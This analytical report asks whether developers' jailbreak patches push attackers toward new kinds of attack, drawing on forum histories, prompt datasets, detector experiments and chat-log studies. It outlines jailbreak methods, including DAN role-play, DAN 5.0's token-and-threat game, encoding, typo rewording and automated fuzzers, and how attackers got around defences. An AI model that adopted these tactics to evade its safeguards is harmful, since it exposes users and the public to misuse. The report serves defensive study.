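# Does patching jailbreaks make attacks on AI models more varied?

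## What counts as a patch, a new attack and a faster rate of invention

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to do something its developer built safeguards to prevent. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons or malware. People have looked for ways around these refusals since chatbots became public, and developers block the ones they learn about. Someone who loses a working jailbreak may invent a new one, reword the old one, take the request to another company's model, or give up. If most people reword the old one, a developer can train against a short list of tricks and expect that to keep working. But if every fix leads to an unfamiliar attack, fixing jailbreaks faster might make the developer's job harder.

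A count of new jailbreaks is not much use if it lumps together jailbreaks that differ widely in scope and effort. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow one works for one request or a handful. CNAS's think tank briefing *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) gives the example of "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a universal jailbreak consisting of a block of text that early ChatGPT users could wrap around almost any forbidden question. Universal jailbreaks also take more work to find, at least on a well-defended model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the safeguards on the first question, four got through all eight, and those four needed an estimated average of 50 hours each.

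### How developers respond

In this report, a patch is any change by the developer meant to stop a known jailbreak, whether by retraining the model or changing the filters around it. Closing the accounts of people who use the jailbreak doesn't count as a patch, because the jailbreak still works for other users.

The slow way to patch a jailbreak is to retrain the model. The developer gathers examples of the attack, trains the model to refuse them, and usually ships the result as part of a new model. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that because retraining is so expensive, the safety training in a deployed model is often months behind the latest attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is an example of new defenses arriving with a new model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it came with new techniques for resisting jailbreaks,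 and the company also tested it on jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. An attacker whose old prompt fails on a new model cannot easily tell whether the developer targeted that prompt or whether other changes to the model broke it. OpenAI also trained Astra to be stricter with users it has flagged as high risk, so two people can send the same prompt in the same week and disagree about whether OpenAI has patched it.

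Filters are much quicker to change. The main kind is the classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic said in its 2025 report that building an updated classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one or two hours, though deploying it could add days. The company expected to make most such updates within 1 to 10 days, and to take weeks to months for attacks that needed a new kind of defence. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the jailbreaks it had learned of privately took longer to fix than it had hoped.

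A classifier can also give attackers useful feedback. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), for example, says that from the June 2026 update onward, Claude Fable 5 users will be notified whenever the system blocks a request and sends it to an older model. An attacker who gets this notice knows at once that the attempt failed and roughly which layer stopped it. In an extreme case, Anthropic gave government testers the classifier's scores, which let them refine their attacks as they went. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits that access with speeding up their discoveries. Ordinary users learn only whether a request was blocked, which is far less informative than a score but more informative than a vague or evasive answer.

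Closing an account takes effect as soon as the company decides to do it, so the delay lies in noticing the misuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, with 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded. Those bans cover every kind of violation, so the total is not a count of jailbreakers. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists general grounds for a ban, such as repeated breaches of the usage policy or signing up from an unsupported country. A banned user therefore learns that the account is closed and how to appeal, but may have to guess which prompt led to the ban.

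It is hard to date a patch, partly because developers run several defences at once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* mentions refusal training, further protections against misuse and monitoring that can stop suspicious activity. Some patches don't follow a public attack, because developers also look for jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models, and planned to keep running automated attacks after release. A company can also announce a fix that outsiders have not confirmed. After testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

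In this report, a defender's update cadence means how often it ships patches and how soon after an attack is discovered. A company can have different cadences for different systems, such as days for its classifiers and months for its models.

### Variants, families and displacement

Suppose a patch blocks a prompt that asks the model to play a character who has no rules. One user changes the character's name and history until the prompt works again. This is a variant, a changed copy that works for the same underlying reason. Another user drops the character and writes the request in a code that the model can decipher but the filter cannot. This attack belongs to a different family, which is a group of attacks that work for the same underlying reason. The family is new if nobody had used coded requests before. A third user pastes the original prompt into a rival company's chatbot, where it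 still works. This is displacement, a move to another model, tool or route instead of a new attack on the patched model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, are especially easy to move to because the developer cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

Producing variants of a jailbreak takes very little effort. Anthropic's own method for updating a classifier starts by asking language models to write variations on a reported jailbreak, and attackers can do the same. Malware writers automated this long ago with polymorphism, in which each copy of a program looks different but does the same thing. Franco (2026) tested two Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests and made hundreds of thousands of attempts, all of which came from four families of technique. The attacks in that study therefore look far more varied when counted by prompt than by family.

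In this report, attacks diversify when the number of families in use grows or when use spreads more evenly among them. More variants alone do not count. People can disagree about how to sort attacks into families, because it takes judgement. A researcher who files every kind of pretence under "role-play" will find less variety than one who separates fictional characters from fictional settings, and many real prompts fit more than one family because they combine role-play with encoding. Comparisons over time are reliable only if the same sorting rules apply throughout.

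A raw count of families has another weakness, which is that a family with three users weighs as much as one with three million. Ecologists have the same trouble with rare species, and a common remedy works here too. Let *p* be each family's share of use. The effective number of families is

exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where the sum runs over all the families. The part in brackets is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread, and the exponential turns it back into a number of families. Four equally popular families give exactly 4. If one of them dominates, the answer falls towards 1.

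Measured variety can rise without anyone inventing a new attack. Suppose four attack families account for 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of use. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × (0.1 × 2.303), or about 0.94, so the effective number of families is exp(0.94), or about 2.6. If a patch removes the largest family and its users spread evenly across the other three, each accounts for a third of use and the effective number rises to 3.0.

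The same patch could have gone other ways:

| What users of the patched family do | Shares afterwards (%) | Effective number | Anything invented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the other three families | 33, 33, 33 | 3.0 | No |
| Give up, or leave for another model | 33, 33, 33 (of far less use) | 3.0 | No |
| Reword the old prompt until it works again | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 2.6 | No |
| All adopt one new family | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 2.6 | Yes |
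| Half adopt one new family, half spread out | 35, 22, 22, 22 | 3.9 | Yes |

In the fourth row, all the attackers have switched to a kind of attack never seen before, yet the effective number has not changed. So we also need to count the families that appear for the first time and track the total volume of use. Without the total volume, many users quitting looks the same as users spreading out across families.

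### Four hypotheses

The simplest view is that patches force attackers to invent new attacks, because people with a working universal jailbreak have little reason to look for another until it stops working. If so, unfamiliar families of attack should appear on the patched model soon after each patch, and a developer who patches twice as often should see more of them. Anthropic expected something similar when it introduced its classifiers, writing that over time "it is likely that jailbreakers will adapt" and find techniques suited to the new defence. It also expected defenders to adapt, and did not predict which side would come out ahead.

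The opposite view is that patches use up the supply of easy attacks, or discourage the people looking for them. If so, new families should become rarer with each round, each should take more hours to find, and total use should shrink. Anthropic has some evidence that patches use up easy attacks. It took about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack its classifiers, split them by date, and trained a new classifier on machine-written variations of the earlier half. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent against the new classifier, which suggests that a fix for one attack covers many others. Anthropic's explanation, in its February 2026 report, was that many of the universal jailbreaks it knew of exploited overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for one might close others that nobody had found yet. But the people who wrote the later prompts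 had never faced the new classifier, so the test measures only how well a patch covers attacks that people had already thought of. It doesn't measure what attackers invent after a patch, which is the point in dispute.

A third possibility is that patches mostly displace attackers to other models. Activity on the patched model falls, activity elsewhere rises by a similar amount, and attackers keep using the old families of attack. This would have been easy in 2025, when, by Anthropic's account, public universal jailbreaks could get round the refusals of most AI models that lacked classifiers like its own. The appeal of moving depends on what the other model can do. The draft scale for grading jailbreaks that Anthropic published in 2026 treats severity in a similar way. A jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been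 serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Attackers should likewise have little reason to invent a new attack on a strong model if a weaker, unpatched one will do the job. Displacement should therefore dominate where models are interchangeable, and patches should force invention, if anywhere, where the patched model can do something its rivals cannot.

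Finally, the rate of invention may have little to do with patches. A new model brings new abilities and new gaps, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a defence which works at launch may weaken after a model update. New users bring new ideas and have time to try them. Bounties also give people a reason to invent attacks. By early 2026 Anthropic was paying up to $45,000 for a novel universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month were trying to earn it. If these factors set the pace, new families of attack should cluster around releases whether or not a patch came first, and their numbers should rise and fall together on patched and unpatched models. The security company ZeroFox saw limited signs of this in June 2026. Its bulletin *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) records talk of alleged jailbreaks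 for two Claude models within a week of their release. The releases set off this chatter, but talk of alleged jailbreaks is weak evidence of invention.

The same patch can have more than one of these effects. It might lead a thousand casual users to switch to another chatbot and five experts to start working on a new attack. Researchers would then correctly find displacement if they studied ordinary traffic and invention if they studied expert forums.

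### Faster than what?

To claim that patching speeds up invention is to compare the rate of new attacks after a patch with the rate there would have been in the same months without it. A before-and-after count doesn't measure that second rate, because other things may have changed too. For example, attackers might produce 4 new families of attack a month on a model, then 9 a month after the developer starts patching weekly. Patching might have caused the increase, but so might a popular new version released at the same time, or a video about jailbreaks that attracted many newcomers.

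The usual remedy is called difference-in-differences. Find a similar model whose developer did not patch, and use its change as an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Say that new families on the unpatched model went from 4 to 7 a month over the same period. The estimated effect of patching is then

(9 − 4) − (7 − 4) = 2

new families a month. Of the five extra families on the patched model, three would have come regardless.

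The calculation assumes that without the patch both models would have followed the same trend. There is good reason to doubt this, because developers patch the models that people are attacking, often just when attacks are picking up. If new attacks on the patched model were already increasing, the calculation counts growth that would have happened anyway as an effect of the patch. If the developer acted at the peak, attacks may decline on their own, and the patch will appear to have deterred them.

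Displacement biases the estimate because it changes the comparison model too. Suppose that patching has no effect on how much people invent, and that both models would have gone from 4 to 7 new families a month. But the patch drives away some attackers who together invent one new family a month, and they switch to the unpatched model. The patched model now shows 6 and the unpatched one 8. The estimate is (6 − 4) − (8 − 4) = −2, as though patching had suppressed two new families a month, when the total across both models is 14 either way. Copying also distorts the estimate. If people devise a new family to beat the patched model and then try it on the other one, it counts as new in both places, so the estimate understates a real effect of the patch or misses it entirely.

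Combining the counts for both models helps with the first problem but gives up the comparison. A better choice is a comparison model that displaced attackers would not want to attack, if one exists. Open-weight models are an obvious place for those attackers to go, although they have the advantage that their developers cannot patch the copies in circulation.

### What goes missing from the record

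Even a well-designed comparison depends on the public record of attacks, which omits most failed attempts. People post the prompt that worked, not the forty that failed, so the record shows discoveries but not the effort behind them. Suppose new families go from 4 to 9 a month while the number of people searching goes from 100 to 300. Total invention has more than doubled, but the average per searcher has fallen by a quarter. Controlled tests can separate these two measures because they record effort, which forum archives do not. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a later version of Anthropic's filters, reports the flaws found during more than 1,700 hours of deliberate attack by human testers.

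Some attacks reported as successful did not work. Franco had three AI judges re-examine every apparent jailbreak and counted only those that a majority confirmed, reasoning that a single judge over-reports. Claims in forum posts and sales pitches are rarely checked by even one independent judge.

Some working attacks stay private. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme sign non-disclosure agreements, and criminals have reason to keep a working method secret. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it knew of no public universal jailbreak against its upgraded classifiers since May 2025, and that the firms it pays to watch private channels had found none there either. It could not tell whether none existed or the firms were missing the channels where they were shared. Company reports on misuse are also limited to what the company detects. The cyber operations in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence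 Report September 2026* (2026) are those that its own team "identified and disrupted".

Secrecy makes this question especially hard to study because it probably varies with how quickly developers patch. If a developer patches published jailbreaks within days, anyone who wants to keep using one has good reason not to publish it. Faster patching could then reduce the number of new families that appear in public even if people invent just as many as before, or more. Someone working from public sources would mistake that drop for evidence that patching discourages attackers.

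Lastly, attacks on famous models get more publicity. A new trick against ChatGPT or Claude gets posts, votes and press coverage, while the same trick against an obscure model may get none. Collections of jailbreaks often have the same bias. Piet and colleagues, for example, sampled prompts from one jailbreak site in proportion to users' votes. The developers of famous models also tend to have the most staff to write patches. Frequent patching and frequent reports of new attacks will therefore appear together in the record even if neither influences the other.

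## Jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt sites

ChatGPT users began sharing jailbreaks on Reddit within weeks of its release in late November 2022. Their posts are dated, and many explain what the poster changed and why, so they are useful for studying how people react when a jailbreak stops working. They are less useful for learning what OpenAI was doing at the time, because the company seldom discussed particular fixes and users guessed at them.

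### The numbered versions of DAN

The DAN prompt was an instruction for ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), a college student named Walker posted it in December 2022 under the name walkerspider. The exact day is uncertain. Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, credits a different user with the first guide to DAN, on 15 December. Kotaku published a screenshot of Walker's conversation that shows the date 14 December, but that date was part of ChatGPT's output as DAN, and Slashdot described it as wrong.

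Other users soon posted numbered sequels:

| Version | Date | What changed, and the reason users gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 16 December 2022 | New wording, because of problems with the original |
| 2.5 | Undated | New wording, after users noticed that words such as "inappropriate" made ChatGPT drop the character |
| 3.0 | 9 January 2023 | New wording, around the time of an alleged OpenAI crackdown |
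| 5.0 | 4 February 2023 | A points game with a threat attached, because asking ChatGPT to "pretend" no longer worked |
| 6.0 and "Simple DAN" | 7 February 2023 | Further versions, to replace ones that OpenAI had made ineffective |

The dates for versions 2.0 to 5.0 come from Know Your Meme, and those for the last two from Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*. The reasons for the new versions are much less certain. Versions 2.0 and 2.5 look like ordinary debugging rather than responses to a patch, since version 2.0 appeared a day after the first guide. Users blamed OpenAI for later failures. Within days of Walker's post, some found that ChatGPT refused certain questions even as DAN, and Walker suspected that the company was closing the loophole. The clearest case is DAN 5.0, by a user called SessionGloomy, which gave ChatGPT 35 tokens, took four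 away for each refusal and threatened the character with extinction at zero. The Washington Post reported that this version came about because users had found that the older wording was no longer enough.

OpenAI declined to comment on DAN to either outlet. Its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told the Post in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model weekly. That makes the users' suspicion plausible but very hard to test, because with weekly updates any new version of DAN would appear within seven days of one, whether or not the update prompted it. The dated versions don't follow a weekly pattern. Version 3.0 came 24 days after 2.0, 5.0 came 26 days after 3.0, and the next two versions followed only three days later. Know Your Meme places a crackdown by OpenAI around 9 January but gives no source.

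It is unclear how well these prompts worked even when they were new. In *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, Gorrell got ChatGPT to adopt the character but could not get it to help steal candy from a gas station. Gorrell also found two Reddit comments reporting failure with the prompt for every one reporting success. Chatbots can answer the same prompt differently on different tries, so a user whose prompt worked once and then failed may have blamed a patch when the difference was due to chance.

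Nearly all of these versions are variants under this report's definitions, because they rely on the same role-play. The threat in DAN 5.0 is a borderline case. Counting threats as a separate family would give one new family in about eight weeks, along with a lot of rewording.

### Why people wrote them

Getahun (2023) interviewed three DAN writers for *Breaking ChatGPT*. SessionGloomy wanted to see whether the filters would fail, and how popular the post would be compared with other DAN makers' posts. David Blunk, who wrote DAN 3.0, described breaking things as fun. Walker, who had spent about an hour and a half testing the original DAN, thought the restrictions were blocking material they shouldn't. DAN 6.0's creator told Vice that ChatGPT had political biases and that exposing its failures would help programmers improve it.

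Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, gave a similar account in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) and compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a game. In early 2023 he started Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could submit jailbreaks, try other people's and vote them up or down.

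People with these different motives probably react differently to a patch. Someone who enjoys the puzzle has a new one whenever a jailbreak fails, and may well invent another jailbreak. Someone competing for votes has a reason to post a new version even if the old one still works, so version numbers can rise without any patches. A user who only wants a particular answer will probably copy the prompt at the top of the list. Forum data mostly misses this last group because they have no reason to post.

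### A year of prompts from 14 sources

The DAN story is based on a handful of posts. A larger source is *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which collected 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 from three subreddits, six Discord servers (chat communities that people join by invitation), three websites and two existing datasets. The researchers identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own tags. As a check, three people labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

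Shen and colleagues compared the text of every pair of jailbreaks, using a measure based on how many single-character edits would turn one into the other. They linked pairs whose similarity was above 0.5, then ran a standard algorithm for finding clusters in a network. This produced 131 groups of similar texts, which the researchers call "communities". About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts, and the prompts in these small groups circulated for 42 days on average. The eleven largest groups lasted 208 days on average.

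The method groups prompts by wording, so the 131 clusters don't correspond to 131 families. Two role-play prompts written from scratch by different people can easily land in different clusters. Among the eleven largest clusters, one contains the original DAN and its close copies, another sets up two characters who contradict each other, and a third puts the conversation in a fictional world. Sorting by underlying trick might put all three in a single family, pretence.

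Nine of the eleven large clusters first appeared between 8 January and 3 April 2023, and the other two in late May and mid-August. This may mean that most of the variety arrived early and few big new ideas followed that year, but a cluster that began in October also had much less time to reach the nine prompts needed to count as large. The collection also has the least data for the weeks when users first complained of patches. Its earliest DAN prompt dates from 8 January, more than three weeks after Walker's post, and its prompts from r/ChatGPT start only in February.

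Most of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 of them, did so only once. Only 28 accounts worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, sharing nine each on average. The most active of these refined and posted 36 prompts across three Discord servers over 250 days, and soon moved from targeting only GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. If patching does lead people to invent new attacks, the evidence is probably in the prompts from these 28 accounts, since most other accounts were not active long enough to respond to a patch.

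Until August 2023, most of each month's new jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord. From September, more than three-quarters came from websites, mainly FlowGPT, where users post prompts of every kind. This shift was not displacement as defined in this report, because the target stayed the same. About 93 per cent of the jailbreaks on FlowGPT were for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

The move may also have changed the kinds of prompts in the collection. When Piet and colleagues rechecked 2,674 distinct entries from the released data, they discarded 1,036 from FlowGPT alone. These were mostly long role-play stories meant to produce explicit content, and they could not be used for any other request. Only about 900 entries were universal jailbreaks. The two newest of the large clusters appeared only on FlowGPT, so even the small amount of new variety in late 2023 may be due more to a new group of users than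 to OpenAI's patches.

### What 240 days online says about patches

Shen and colleagues found five jailbreaks that succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. The success rates come from tests on versions of the models from March 2023, and the 240 days measure only how long people could find the text. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the oldest prompt still worked on day 240 or OpenAI had patched it by then.

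Shen and colleagues also tried the same jailbreaks on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had kept available to programmers. They combined questions that OpenAI's policies forbid with 55 prompts from the eleven large clusters and 129 from the small ones.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Large clusters, average success (%) | Large clusters, best prompt (%) | Small clusters, average success (%) | Small clusters, best prompt (%) |
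|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 69 | 99.8 | 64 | 100 |
| June 2023 | 67 | 99.7 | 61 | 100 |
| November 2023 | 10 | 48 | 16 | 87 |

Almost nothing changed between March and June 2023. This is hard to reconcile with the belief on Reddit that OpenAI was breaking jailbreaks every few days, although the ChatGPT website may have had protections that the API versions lacked. API users faced very little pressure from patches that spring, so the large clusters that appeared by early April cannot be responses to strong pressure, at least among those users.

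In the November version, by contrast, adding a well-known jailbreak made questions less likely to succeed. Plain questions succeeded 42 per cent of the time, because the list included mild topics such as legal and financial advice, but adding the jailbreak cut that to 10 per cent. The model even refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum was placed inside one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text itself.

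Rewording weakened that safeguard considerably. Adding typing errors to a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's success from 48 to 86 per cent, and it typically took fewer than ten attempts to beat a prompt's original score. The gains were smaller for the average prompt, which reached 39 per cent at most. Researchers did this rewording with automatic tools, so the results show only what forum users could have done. Still, they are a good reason to expect variants of existing prompts after a patch of this kind, since attackers may not need a new type of attack.

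The collection ends about seven weeks after the November release, so it is hard to see what forum users did next. Five of the eleven large clusters were still spreading after that release, and the other six had already stopped. One of those six was the cluster of original DAN prompts, and Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's continued patching may be the reason it stopped. But its last prompt dates from 11 October, almost four weeks before the November release, so the November patch cannot be the cause.

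Jailbreaks were longest on average in June, September and November 2023, the months in which OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. This pattern does fit a reaction to updates, and prompt writers may have been adding instructions to old prompts to get past new defences. However, the correlation between length and success was weak (0.16) and could easily have been due to chance.

### A detector that retrained itself every week

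If most new jailbreaks are reworked old ones, a filter should keep up by learning from each week's examples. Piet and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks from February to December 2023. Their main source was 188 archived snapshots of Jailbreak Chat, which recorded each prompt's votes over time. After removing prompts that needed several turns of conversation or had no place to insert a forbidden request, they had 76 distinct jailbreaks.

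The snapshots record votes but not how often each jailbreak was used, so the researchers simulated users. They assumed that half were novices who picked jailbreaks in proportion to total net votes, and half were experienced users who favoured those gaining votes fastest. They drew ten jailbreaks a day this way, for about 3,000 examples, and paired each with a different harmful request. They added the roughly 900 universal jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' data, a few dozen from real chatbot conversations, and 19,650 harmless prompts.

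They first trained a detector on one month of human-labelled data and did not retrain it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 per cent to 5.5 per cent over the next nine months. They then tried retraining, using either human labels or the detector's own. When using its own labels, the current detector labels the new week's prompts, and the next version trains on those labels as if they were correct. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a fixed rate of false alarms, which are harmless prompts that the detector flagged.

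| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining afterwards | False alarms (%) | Jailbreaks caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 0.1 | 95.8 |
| One month | Weekly, own labels | 0.1 | 99.7 |
| One month | Weekly, human labels | 0.1 | 99.7 |
| One week | None | 0.3 | 95.5 |
| One week | Weekly, own labels | 0.3 | 97.3 |
| One week | Monthly, own labels | 0.3 | 95.6 |
| One week | Every two months, own labels | 0.3 | 95.5 |
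| One week | Weekly, human labels | 0.3 | 99.8 |

The detector needed no further human help when it started with a month of good data. With only a week of data, retraining it weekly on its own labels helped somewhat, but retraining it monthly was barely better than not retraining it at all.

The method works because the jailbreaks changed slowly. A prompt that appears in week ten usually resembles something from week nine, so the week-nine detector labels it correctly. The week-ten detector then learns the prompt's new features, which prepares it for a slightly stranger prompt in week eleven. The method fails on a wholly new technique because the current detector labels the attack harmless, and the next detector learns from that label to let similar prompts through.

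Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two automated attack methods, AutoDAN and GCG, that were not in their data. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer, it caught 10 per cent of the AutoDAN attacks and 14 per cent of the GCG ones. A second system, which judged prompts by their effect rather than their wording, caught 51 and 79 per cent. Whenever a model gave a harmful answer, this system separated the suspected jailbreak from the request, attached ten other harmful requests to it and checked whether the model answered those too. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on ordinary jailbreaks, but its performance did not decline over the ten months.

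In the final month, the fixed detector still caught 94.5 per cent of jailbreaks, although it was trained only on examples about eight months old or older. It should have done much worse if people had been inventing new families of jailbreaks all year.

But two things make that inference uncertain. The 3,000 sampled examples come from only 76 jailbreaks, so each appears about 39 times on average with different requests attached, and a detector can easily recognise a jailbreak it was exposed to the week before. The voting model also favours old prompts, because a jailbreak popular in March keeps most of its votes in November even if it no longer works.

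The dates are also a problem. Piet and colleagues treated each jailbreak as new on the day its net votes peaked and ignored its earlier votes. But Shen and colleagues report that Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023, and the prompts they took from it all date from February to May. Some of the "new" jailbreaks of late 2023 may be spring jailbreaks that peaked late, so part of the measured drift may be a change in which jailbreaks were popular. Creo and colleagues, covered in the next section, studied two million real chatbot conversations, so they didn't have to infer use from votes.

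The biggest limitation is that Piet and colleagues assume attackers do not know about the detector or try to evade it. The detector never blocked a prompt from anyone in the data. The results therefore show that weekly updates can keep pace with people who are not trying to evade the detector, but not whether the updates would make those people more inventive. The typing errors that weakened OpenAI's November safeguard suggest that people who made even a little effort to evade the detector would be harder to handle than people who made none.

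### Fortnightly retests in early 2024

Testing the same attacks repeatedly gives a better idea of when patches take effect. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024; later retitled *JailbreakRadar*) retested known attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. Its human-written attacks were the three prompts with the most votes on Jailbreak Chat.

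On GPT-3.5, human-written prompts abruptly lost most of their effect on 16 February 2024, as did most attacks that disguised the request through encoding or translation. GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, which write or mutate prompts automatically, remained fairly effective. On GPT-4, most attacks worked about as well at the end of the study as at the start.

On 16 February, OpenAI switched programmers who asked for "GPT-3.5" without specifying a version from the June 2023 version to a newer one, which explains the date. Many of them had therefore kept using a model that was easy to jailbreak for three months after the tougher November version came out. GPT-4 users stayed on a single version throughout. For these users, patches were large but infrequent, unlike the continuous contest that Reddit users described in 2023.

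Testing a fixed list of attacks can show which ones a patch stops, but not what people invent afterwards. The attacks that keep working still give some indication of how attackers could respond. An update that defeats a popular prompt does much less against a program that writes new prompts, so attackers with such a program could have got around the February update without thinking of anything new themselves.

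### Forums, private servers and bounties up to 2026

The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected its posts. It had over 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Reddit cited its rule against interfering with the normal use of the site. In the same week, users noticed that X's new terms of service would prohibit jailbreaking from 15 January 2026. PiunikaWeb also reported that GitHub was removing collections of jailbreaks and that former subreddit members were moving to Discord and decentralised platforms.

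Banning r/ChatGPTJailbreak did not patch any model, so every prompt posted there still worked just as well the next day for anyone who had kept a copy. The ban may have slowed the invention of new jailbreaks by splitting up people who learned from one another, or deprived casual users of an easy place to find prompts. It certainly removed one of the main places where researchers could observe jailbreaking.

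A move to Discord can also delay an attack's appearance on public sites. In 2023, one large cluster of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found that its users had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Suppose people on a private server invent an attack in January, the developer ships an unrelated patch in March, and the attack reaches a public forum in May. A researcher reading only the forum would see a new attack two months after the patch and could easily mistake it for a response to the patch.

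Some jailbreakers still publish their work. The best known, who uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator, has posted a collection of jailbreaks for many companies' models. Pliny's claims about Claude Fable 5 come up later in this report. Such collections help attackers, but they also help developers, who can use the jailbreaks in their next round of training.

Money, like fear of a patch, is a reason not to publish a jailbreak. By early April 2023 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had written that the company was "considering starting a bounty program", as Metz reported. By early 2026 Anthropic was paying for universal jailbreaks and requiring secrecy from the people who found them. People who wrote DAN prompts in 2023 could expect little more than upvotes, and even then SessionGloomy told Getahun of a new jailbreak so "extreme" that it might never be released. Someone with an equally strong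 attack in 2026 has better reasons to keep it private, while someone who slightly rewords an old prompt has little to sell and loses nothing by posting it. Public collections from recent years therefore probably overrepresent variants of old prompts relative to new families.

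## Two million chatbot conversations before and after model updates

Forum posts come mostly from people who enjoy writing jailbreaks and want others to see them. Chat logs record whatever users typed, so they also include other people's attempts, even failed ones. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, examined more than two million logged conversations. They concluded that models had become safer but users' jailbreaks had not become more sophisticated, which they see as evidence against an escalating arms race.

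### How the study sorted conversations

The 2,224,629 conversations come from six public datasets. About nine in ten are from LMSYS-Chat-1M or WildChat. LMSYS-Chat-1M was collected on a site where people try out many developers' chatbots, and WildChat on a free ChatGPT service whose users agreed to have their chats published. The rest include chats that people shared online and records from two public contests at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

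Creo and colleagues sorted the conversations by toxicity score, an automatic rating of how offensive or harmful a text is. If both the user's and the model's messages scored above 0.5, the conversation counted as a successful jailbreak. If only the user's did, it counted as a failed one. Everything else was normal. This gave 36,288 successful and 73,941 failed jailbreaks. The researchers then took up to 10,000 conversations of each type from each dataset, for a subsample of 103,981, and scored the messages on 12 measures of complexity:

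| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Length (several versions) | How much the user wrote, for example in words |
| Type-token ratio | Different words as a share of all words |
| Compression | How little a standard algorithm can shrink the text, since repetitive text shrinks more |
| Tokens per byte | How many pieces a language model needs to encode a given amount of text |
| Log-likelihood | How hard the text is for a small language model to predict |
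| Word frequencies | How far the mix of common and rare words departs from the usual pattern |
| Readability | School-grade formulas of the kind used to rate textbooks |
| Cognitive load | How many people, places and things a reader must keep in mind |
| Coherence (two versions) | How much successive messages overlap in words, names and sentence structure |

### Very small differences

Creo and colleagues reported differences between groups as Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random message from the first group scores higher than a random message from the second, minus the probability that it scores lower. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. They treated values between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

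Across 36 comparisons between the three types of conversation, the average delta was 0.016. Ignoring ties, that is like one group scoring higher 51 times out of 100. Only three comparisons passed 0.15 in either direction, so the average isn't small because large positive and negative differences cancelled out. Messages in successful jailbreaks were longer than normal ones (0.20), had a lower type-token ratio (−0.18) and scored lower on compression (−0.16). These may be a single difference, since longer messages in the data also tended to score lower on the other two measures.

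Creo and colleagues infer that human ingenuity sets a ceiling on jailbreaks, and that users are "stuck" beneath it. They also tested whether complexity follows a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are unusually common, and found that it never did. They take this as further evidence of a limit, but a distribution can have fewer extreme values than a power law and still have no maximum. A simpler explanation for the similar scores is that people who get what they want with an easy prompt have no reason to write a harder one.

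WildChat offers some support for this explanation. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), who introduced the dataset in *WildChat*, counted 9,845 uses of its seven most prominent jailbreak prompts. Five of the seven drew a toxic answer more than 60 per cent of the time. Many of the jailbreaks in the logs were exact copies of prompts circulating online, and just 211 users sent the most common one, for erotica, 3,903 times.

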